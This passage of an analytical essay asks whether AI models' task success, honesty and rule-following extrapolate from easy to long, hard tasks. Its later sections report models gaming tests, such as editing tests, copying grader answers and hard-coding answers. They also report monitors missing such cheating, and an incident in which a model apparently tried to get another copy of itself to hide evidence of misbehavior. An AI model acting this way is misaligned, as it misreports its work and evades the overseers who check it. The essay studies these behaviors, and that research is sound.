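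Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so much of that jump could be noise. That hardly matters for the forecast, because a 12-hour horizon that doubled every four months from February would reach nearly 70 hours by December, and even a 5.3-hour horizon would reach 30. In March, Cotra guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could build the tasks to measure it.

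The January forecast failed because it gave too much weight to the slower growth of earlier years, so its failure is not evidence against METR's curves for individual models. But Cotra saw signs that the curves might underestimate what agents can do on some long projects. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game. Each project would take a person weeks or months, and the results were better than a naive reading of the agents' time horizons suggested. The projects were very precisely specified, and Cotra thought agents might already have time horizons of more than 100 hours on such work.

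A few successes on very long projects don't prove, however, that the curve fitted to Opus 4.6's results is wrong for such projects. The curve predicts success on about one in ten 500-hour tasks, and people are more likely to write about projects that worked than about those that failed. To show that the curve is wrong, somebody would have to choose the projects in advance and count the failures.

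METR's record best supports the claim that time horizons keep growing exponentially from model to model. The trend held up after new tasks, software corrections and several critical reanalyses, although forecasters who relied on the older, slower rate predicted too little growth. A company can reasonably expect next year's model to handle longer software tasks than this year's. The record gives much less support to a specific prediction for one model, such as a 16% success rate on tasks eight times as long as any it has tried.

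## When does success collapse or beat the trend instead of fading?

Unexpected results are easier to interpret on puzzles that get larger under the same rules than on METR's tasks, which differ in much more than length.

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that success collapses as problems grow. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a single row swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

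The models had to list every move without running any code, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

| Puzzle | What makes it larger | Where success fell to near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | More disks | Eight or nine disks (255 or 511 moves) |
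| Checker Jumping | More checkers of each color | Four of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | More pairs of actors and agents | Three pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | More blocks | About 30 blocks, for DeepSeek-R1 |

Success fell within each puzzle as the number of moves grew, but the number of moves predicted success poorly across different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at the 11-move River Crossing.

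The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until near the size where success collapsed. There the chains became shorter, although most models had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Putting a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack problem-solving skills that generalize to larger problems. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues had similarly argued, using multi-digit multiplication and other tasks, that such models can't reliably combine many simple steps.

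### What the critics got right

The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus. It contained many mistakes, and Lawsen later said it was meant as a joke, according to The Decoder. But anyone can check its main points.

River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues tested these unsolvable puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. They later dropped these sizes and pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. The mistake therefore invalidates the results for six or more pairs, but not the collapse at smaller sizes.

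Another explanation for the collapse is that the answer may not fit within the token limit. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move, so twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks. But models were already failing at eight disks, where the answer needs only about 2,600 tokens.

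Lawsen replies that models may stop early by choice, and cites one that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". This can't fully explain the failures, because many answers contained illegal moves long before the end. On ten-disk puzzles, which take 1,023 moves, the first mistake typically came within about 100 moves. A later rerun of the Tower of Hanoi test, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), found no cut-off answers.

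Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the fifteen-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could list every move themselves. The program result matters to a manager whose agent can run code, while the move-listing result matters more to somebody relying on a model to follow a long checklist.

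Even a sympathetic essay, Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

### A cliff on one scale can be a slope on another

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets steadily worse as the number of moves grows can seem to fail all at once when its success is plotted against the number of disks.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive a curve of this kind. They assume that a model makes small errors in picking out the relevant parts of its text, and that these errors add up until they push it into a wrong output. The curve has two parameters, one of which roughly counts the directions in which the model can go wrong. If that number is 2, the formula simplifies to

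p = 1 − 2^(−(m/c)²)

where c is the length of the task and m is the length at which success is 50%. The next table measures length in moves and puts the 50% point at seven disks.

| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 99.999% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 50% |
| 8 | 255 | 16% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1% |

This looks like a collapse, though the imagined model works the same way at every puzzle size. The pattern also resembles DeepSeek-R1's success rate, which was 18% at eight disks and near zero at nine. A constant 1% risk of error per move would fit those results worse, because it would already cut success to 73% at five disks.

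Extrapolating from a smooth curve can therefore be as dangerous as extrapolating across a real break. At five disks, the formula predicts about one failure in 110,000 attempts. A team that stopped testing there would see perfect scores and no sign that the success rate would drop to one half at seven disks.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, using three models and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models a simple rule for each move and asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The curve fitted well, so they see no need for a "collapse of reasoning" to explain the failures. A good fit doesn't prove that their mechanism is right, though. The number of moves also doesn't fully explain the failures, since Shojaee and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet make its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten.

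### Later tests of the same puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, which should help if long answers are the problem. The model still began to struggle at around eight disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a more extreme version, a system that requests one move at a time and takes repeated votes on each. It solved the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

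Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also repeated River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Larger boats leave more legal moves to choose from. Measuring difficulty by the number of pairs and extending the trend from the small puzzles would have wrongly predicted failure on the large ones.

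Many of the limits are higher for newer models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on a version of Blocks World in which it had to dig blocks out of separate towers and stack them in order. The model solved some puzzles with more than 100 blocks to dig out and stack. As the puzzles grew, there was a range of sizes where it solved some and failed others. The rules differ from Apple's version, so the sizes aren't directly comparable, but this is far beyond what DeepSeek-R1 could do.

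*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 on a test built from chains of "front" and "behind" relations. At medium or high reasoning effort, the model was nearly perfect up to size 1,024. At size 2,048, it still answered 94% of the original questions correctly, but only 65% of logically equivalent ones. Testing only the original questions would have missed most of the decline.

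The shape of the decline also differs between models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 stayed close to perfect on the longest logic problems, while GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40%. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues ran six models on nine puzzles, and no model lasted longest on all of them. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest on Checker Jumping, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzles' difficulty levels are loosely defined, so it is hard to judge from these results how steep each decline was.

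### Four causes of a break

Success can break from the trend because of a limit on resources, a faulty task, a change of strategy or a missing skill. Each cause tends to show up differently in the data.

When a model runs out of tokens or time, the failures are mostly unfinished answers, and the finished ones stay accurate. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that almost all finished answers were correct in a test with a limit of 24,000 tokens. Counting unfinished answers as failures brought accuracy down to 87% on the original questions and 79% on the equivalent ones. *CodeWalk* (2026) reports a sharper drop on a task where models had to work out how the running time of chained programs grows with input size. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, fell from 54% on single programs to 4% on chains of two, almost entirely because it ran out of time. GPT-5.6-Sol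 declined gradually, from 69% on single programs to 35% on chains of ten.

No model can solve a faulty task, however capable it is or often it tries. A fault can also make an easy task look harder than a difficult one. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved all five trivial versions of a puzzle called Solo, none of the five easy ones, all five normal ones and four of the five hard ones. Its answers to the easy ones were also unusually short. Something was probably wrong with those five puzzles or the way the model received them, since a real gap in ability would be unlikely to disappear at the next level of difficulty.

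When a model changes strategy, the pattern of its errors or the form of its answers changes too. Raju and Netrapalli's curve didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all, because the accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. They suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow one method, the curve fitted. That supports their explanation, although they didn't directly observe the model switching methods.

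Such a change may not show up in success rates alone. When Bohnet and colleagues put two of the wanted blocks in each tower instead of one, Gemini 3 Pro's overall success rate stayed at about 58%, but its valid plans were now about 25% to 35% longer than necessary. This suggests that it had switched to a cruder method.

The shorter chains of thought in Apple's experiment may also reflect a change of strategy, in which the model stops attempting a full search. GPT-5's reasoning also got shorter on a puzzle called Galaxies, from about 21,000 tokens on easy versions, where it solved two of five, to 5,400 on hard ones, where it solved none. On another puzzle, Keen, it also solved none of the hard versions, but it used more tokens than on any easier version, about 40,000. A drop in reasoning length is therefore worth investigating, but the lack of a drop doesn't mean that the model is still solving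 the puzzles.

If a model lacks a skill, its failures concentrate at the steps that require it, and it fails there repeatedly. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this in Checker Jumping by asking models for one move at a time. The models almost never got most moves wrong, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each had a few positions where they chose the wrong move more than half the time. These positions differed between models. Extra votes didn't help, because the model kept choosing the same wrong move.

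When made to plan eight moves ahead at uncertain points, o4-mini could handle 13 checkers of each color instead of 11. It lacked the ability to find the right move from the current position alone, and planning ahead partly made up for that. An evaluator who finds a missing skill should therefore be careful about saying that the model can't do the task at all.

### Problems that fell ahead of schedule

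A change of method or resources can also push success above the trend. When Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, it became more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 27% of 300 puzzles when asked directly and 56% of a smaller set when it worked as an agent. The sets differ, so the exact gain is uncertain, but a forecast based on direct answers would have been much too low.

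The biggest surprises of 2026 came in mathematics. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the result. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for liquids and gases (Freiberger, 2026, *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*).

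Then, in November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge reports guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. An earlier Scientific American article about a smaller advance by Claude on prime numbers, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, had said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before.

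Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are both Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve such a problem or substantially help solve one. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* (Reynolds) gives the median answers for 2030 as 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert answer of 60% for 2040.

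The forecasting site Metaculus set a stricter test, in which an AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. The median forecast for its question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had taken part.

These forecasts were too cautious about the mathematics, but by less than the dates suggest. An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and the Metaculus forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance of success before 2030. The Clay Institute's rules also delay the official answer until at least two years after publication, which is why Dan Mayland, the superforecaster Reynolds interviewed, gave only a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030. Alpöge's guidance may rule out the Riemann proof under the Metaculus rules. Even so, two solutions within three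 months are stronger evidence than one would have been that the forecasts were too low.

Like Cotra's forecast, these were about future models, so they don't show that any one model's success curve was wrong.

### Why human effort is a poor guide to open problems

METR measures difficulty by timing people who complete a task, but nobody has completed an open problem. The Riemann hypothesis stood for 167 years, but that measures calendar time rather than work. Many years of failed attempts show that the methods people tried didn't work, but not how hard it would be for a system with different strengths to find a proof. Mayland worried about this when forecasting, because AI can be surprisingly good at things people find hard.

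Proofs also have a feature that most jobs lack: checking one is far easier than finding it. If its steps are written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check them all, as one did for the Riemann proof. A research team can therefore make many attempts, discard the failures and publish a single success. A success curve gives the chance for one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the checker is perfect, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

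1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 attempts it is 95%.

This makes the far end of the success curve much more important. Suppose a problem would take people 100 years of full-time work, or about 200,000 hours. Curve A from the running example gives the model one chance in 10,000 of solving it, and Curve B gives it practically none. A manager who needs one reliable result would treat both as zero. But a laboratory that can run 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success under Curve A and almost none under Curve B. Neither curve can be trusted that far out, but the example shows how a difference in success rate too small to notice in a single attempt can determine whether a large search succeeds.

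The calculation fails if attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 1% is an average over many problems, and the model has a 50% chance per attempt on 2% of them and no chance on the rest. After 100 attempts, it will have solved about 2% of the problems rather than 63%. On most tasks, METR's repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, which suggests that real tasks are often closer to this case.

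Reasoning can make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measures how often a model's wrong answers to the same question coincide. On a set of 500 math problems, the rate was above 0.45 for the reasoning models and below that for the others. A perfect checker would reject these repeated mistakes, but each one still wastes an attempt. Changing the approach or switching models between attempts should help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that models get stuck in different places.

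An imperfect checker causes a different problem. If 1% of attempts are right and the checker also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. More attempts won't lower that share. Lean makes such errors very unlikely for the steps of a proof, but it doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the one people care about. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes problem is solved as written, but that the method relies on a feature missing from the problem many experts had in mind, so some of them may call it a loophole.

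Repeated attempts help the manager much less than they help a mathematician. If an engineer needs two hours to review each attempt at a two-day job, checking 100 of them takes 200 hours, more than twelve times as long as doing the job. Judgment-heavy work may have no reliable check at all. Repeated attempts are more useful to a cyberattacker, who usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked. Unless failed attempts alert the defenders, the attacker can keep trying, so a 1% success rate in testing should give an evaluator little reassurance.

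## Do honesty and rule-following hold up as tasks get harder?

A success curve shows the share of jobs a model completes, but not what the model does on the rest. The model may report that it is stuck, hand in faulty work as finished, or cheat, for example by editing the tests that check its code. A manager would much rather hear about a failed job immediately than discover it a month later.

These behaviors need their own curves because easy tasks give a model little occasion for any of them. A model that has just fixed a five-minute bug has no failure to admit and nothing to gain from a shortcut. The rate of an unwanted behavior at difficulty d is roughly

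rate(d) = s(d) × r(d)

where s is the share of tasks on which the situation that prompts the behavior arises, and r is how often the model then shows the behavior.

Suppose that whenever the model in the running example can't do a job, it reports that it can't half the time and hands in faulty work as finished the other half. If its success rate follows Curve A, the results are as follows.

| Human time for the task | Jobs the model can't do | Faulty work handed in as finished | Share of finished work that is right |
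|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7% | 4% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 84% | 42% | 27% |

The model is equally honest about its failures in every row. It just has far more failures to be honest about on long jobs.

Easy tasks are also a poor way to measure r. If the team runs 200 different five-minute tasks and the model never hands in faulty work as finished, the team can be 95% confident that the overall rate on such tasks is below 1.5%. But the model would get stuck on only about 15 of those tasks, so r could still be as high as 18%. At that value, the model would hand in faulty work as finished on 15% of sixteen-hour jobs.

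To extrapolate the rate, the team therefore needs the prompting situation to occur often enough in the tested range to measure r, and needs to know how r changes with difficulty. The first is the overlap requirement, applied to situations instead of kinds of task. The forecasts of rare behavior by Jones and colleagues don't remove either requirement, because they don't extend to harder tasks.

### Tasks with no honest solution

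To see what its model does when stuck, the team can make short jobs impossible instead of waiting for long ones. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in two existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. If the correct output for some input was 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. They told the models in the prompt to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking the rules. In the formula above, s is 1 and the pass rate measures r.

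GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of altered software issues from SWE-bench. It cheated on 2.9% of self-contained puzzles from the hard section of LiveCodeBench, which were altered in the same way. The kind of task may explain only part of this gap, because the models also had more tools on the SWE-bench tasks, which tends to increase cheating.

Among the SWE-bench tasks, models cheated more when the original task was easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand the code even to cheat, and that this takes longer on a hard task. If so, r can fall as tasks get harder while s rises, and the overall rate can rise or fall. In the example, if r fell from 50% at two hours to 20% at sixteen, the model would hand in faulty work as finished on 25% of the shorter jobs and 17% of the longer ones.

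The value of r also depends heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time with a prompt that told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Both prompts prohibited changing the tests.

Letting the model end the run by flagging the task for a person also reduced cheating. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A test without such an option could greatly overstate how often a model would cheat in a company where it can ask for help. A test could just as easily understate cheating if the company's own prompts are careless.

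### More honest work, same shortcuts

Most hard jobs have an honest solution, but it takes a lot of work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on data processing, log analysis and similar work, with a standard and a hard version of each step. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but the same available shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a file meant for the grader. A typical honest success took 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones.

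| Model | Cheating rate, standard version | Cheating rate, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |

The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, though the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself. The order of the models hardly changed, so the standard versions predicted the ranking well, but they predicted the rates badly, especially for the models that had cheated least. The rate rose by two thirds for o3 and almost sixfold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

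Thaman interprets the results as evidence of a difficulty threshold, below which training suppresses cheating and above which it stops working. But the study tested only two levels of difficulty, which isn't enough to tell a threshold from a steady rise in cheating. The hard versions also differed from the easy ones in several ways, so the extra work may not be the only cause of the increase.

A second experiment linked the steps into chains of up to seven. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. In all four types of work, the fifth step is the first whose result the model can't check for itself, for example because the grader uses hidden data. Tests on chains of up to four steps would not have revealed the jump, because they didn't include the situation that apparently caused it. The size of the jump is uncertain,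 since each model ran only five chains of each length.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports an even larger difference between two sets of tasks. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, which supplies most of the tasks in the time-horizon suite. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the RE-Bench research problems, which implies a rate of about 30%. METR mentions three possible reasons for the difference. RE-Bench tasks may be harder, the model could see the code that scored its work on them, and it ran with different tools and prompts. The comparison therefore shows that a cheating rate measured on one set of tasks can greatly underestimate the rate on another, but it doesn't show that difficulty caused the difference.

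Larger programs also leave more room for code that passes its tests but is wrong. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but hidden tests checked the features in combination, as the specification required. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

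Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of cheating. Some of it clearly is cheating, since one agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. But an agent that tries honestly and fails to make the features work together also leaves a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, so the gap probably reflects both cheating and inability. The manager sees the same misleading row of passed tests in both cases, but stricter rules would help only with the cheating.

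### Cheating distorts the success curve

Cheating also makes it harder to estimate the length of tasks a model can complete. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon suite in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs where it detected cheating.

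| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. For comparison, the reasonable alternative curve fits that Barry tried changed the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It thought the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

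If a model cheats mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail, discarding the runs where it cheated removes mostly failures and makes the model look better. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for extrapolation. Counting those runs as failures can make a model look worse than it is, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there.

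### Can a model tell which tasks it will fail?

A model can't report a failure it doesn't detect. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) gave 38 models an exam of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had a clean version and a version with an irrelevant passage added, and the models answered every version several times. In separate conversations, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it.

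The ratings predicted success only weakly. Their correlation with accuracy on the clean problems was −0.185, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell in a straight line as rated difficulty rose.

| Model's own rating of the clean problem | Correct, clean version | Correct, with irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 67% | 49% |
| Second quarter | 68% | 53% |
| Third quarter | 59% | 49% |
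| Hardest quarter | 38% | 32% |

The models could identify many of the hardest problems but could barely rank the rest. If a manager accepted a model's answers only on the half of the problems it rated easier, accuracy would rise from 60% to 67%. With the irrelevant passage, the same rule would raise accuracy from 47% to 51%.

The passage lowered accuracy most on problems that the models rated as easy. This is partly because 42% of the pairings of model and problem in the hardest quarter had no correct answers even without the passage, so they couldn't get worse, compared with 14% in the easiest quarter. The models also rated the problems about 0.2 points easier with the passage than without it, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

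A difficulty rating differs somewhat from confidence in an answer. A model that has worked on a problem for an hour has more information about whether it will succeed than one that has only read the question. The exam is therefore stronger evidence against asking a model in advance which tasks to give it than against acting on its reports of trouble partway through a task.

A manager who checked only whether the reasoning was coherent would have missed most of the additional errors. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the models gave one in 93% of responses to clean problems and 92% of responses to problems with the passage. The final answer followed from the reasoning in 86% and 85% of cases, respectively.

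### Consistent and random errors

A model that breaks a rule every time it gets stuck calls for different precautions than one that does so unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two patterns by running a model many times on the same question and splitting its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance how much its answers differ from one run to the next. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. For a software test that the model's code passes with probability p, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the parts are

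error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

so incoherence equals p. It is zero if the code always fails the test and 50% if the code passes half the time.

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, generally at least 30 times per question, on science questions, software issues and questions about AI safety. The errors were most incoherent on the questions that took the most reasoning or the most actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, which could explain the pattern, but it also appeared between long and short runs on the same question, even though their accuracy was about the same.

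Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, although the second trend was noisy.

If this pattern holds for honesty, a handful of runs could be enough to describe a model's behavior on short tasks but not on long ones. A team that saw no cheating in five runs of a two-hour task would have to allow for more variation in a sixteen-hour task. Random errors are easier to reduce than bias, however, because averaging the answers from n runs divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on science questions. Averaging is less useful when an agent takes actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

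Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they studied tasks with well-defined targets, and believe that faulty targets did not meaningfully affect their results. They warn that bias, or consistent error, could dominate where developers have rewarded the wrong thing in training. Cheating on tests may be such a case. METR found that o3 eventually cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched what the user wanted, and it answered no each time.

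Mistakes caused by a lack of ability can also be consistent, as METR's repeated runs show. An evaluator should therefore measure how much a model's misbehavior varies between runs on each kind of task before deciding whether a second attempt or a vote among several attempts would help.

### Cheating that evaluators miss

All these cheating rates include only detected cheating. Cheating is easiest to detect when the model explains what it is doing. Among models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification, often that cheating was a sensible way to save time. A monitor looking for such statements would miss the other 28%. Anthropic research from 2025, which Thaman cites, also found that models' written reasoning can leave out hints that influenced their answers.

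Cheating can get harder to detect as tasks get more complex. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to look for cheating in runs that had passed impossible tests. They caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 made a change that contradicted its instructions and described it as necessary for compatibility with older software.

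A monitor that misses more cheating on harder tasks can hide a rise in the cheating rate. If a model cheats on 10% of simple tasks and 18% of complex ones, and the monitor catches 87% of the cheating on simple tasks but 50% on complex ones, the team will record rates of 8.7% and 9% and conclude that difficulty makes almost no difference. To correct this, the team needs to estimate the monitor's detection rate at each difficulty, for example from runs already known to contain cheating.

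A low recorded rate of misbehavior can be a reason for concern. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behavior, but it would worry more if future models showed much less of it, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

### Does training on easy tasks carry over to hard ones?

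Developers can most easily train good behavior on tasks that people can check, and they hope it will persist on tasks that are too hard to check. The closest experiments mostly concern accuracy, and those published in 2024 had encouraging results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that models that write answers don't necessarily carry their training over to harder problems, but that reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, can. Developers can use a reward model's scores to train other models.

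Kordi and colleagues got less favorable results with a finer division of difficulty. They took six sets of questions, including school science, mathematics and general reasoning, and estimated the difficulty of every question from the recorded results of more than 4,000 language models on each set, using the simplest version of item response theory. They sorted each set into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

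Training helped most on bins close in difficulty to the training bin. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and at large gaps some models did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighboring bins, but their performance dropped quickly from the middle of the scale onward. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, training on the hardest questions also made models worse at the easy ones.

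The studies measured difficulty differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. The 2024 studies relied largely on human judgments, such as school grade, which can be a poor guide to difficulty for models. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in one set of math problems and −0.08 in another. If the labels are that unreliable, a model trained on "easy" questions is also being trained on many that are hard for models. The 2024 studies also used only two or three levels of difficulty, so their easy and hard questions were often close in difficulty. Hase and colleagues themselves noticed that the benefits could decline when the gap was large.

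Hase and colleagues compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with itself before training. On the school science questions, training on any one difficulty bin barely changed accuracy on the others. Easy questions were therefore about as useful as hard ones only because neither helped much.

The newer results don't refute the finding about reward models, because Kordi and colleagues trained models only to write answers, by showing them correct examples. Their models were also small, and even their hardest tasks were exam questions rather than jobs lasting days. The experiments are good evidence that the benefits of training can fade as the difficulty gap between training and test tasks grows, but they are a poor basis for estimating how fast the benefits would fade in a large current model.

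Thaman compares honesty more directly, using DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. On the standard tasks, V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. On the hard versions, the rates were 3.9% and 22.3%. V3 still cheated much less than R1-Zero on the hard versions, even though its rate rose more than sixfold. The later training differed in more ways than one, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

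## Which checks can reveal that an easy-to-hard trend is breaking?

A team that extends a success curve or cheating rate to longer jobs needs to find out when the trend stops holding, preferably before the manager relies on it. Several checks can help, and most work better if the team writes down its prediction, and what would count as a failure, before it sees the results.

### Hide the hardest tasks and predict them

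The most direct check is for the team to set aside its longest tasks, fit the curve to the others and predict the results on the tasks it set aside. If its tasks run up to two hours, it can first fit the curve to those of up to 15 minutes, then repeat the check with cut-offs at 30 minutes and one hour. The 15-minute cut-off tests a prediction across three doublings in task length, the same as going from two hours to the manager's sixteen.

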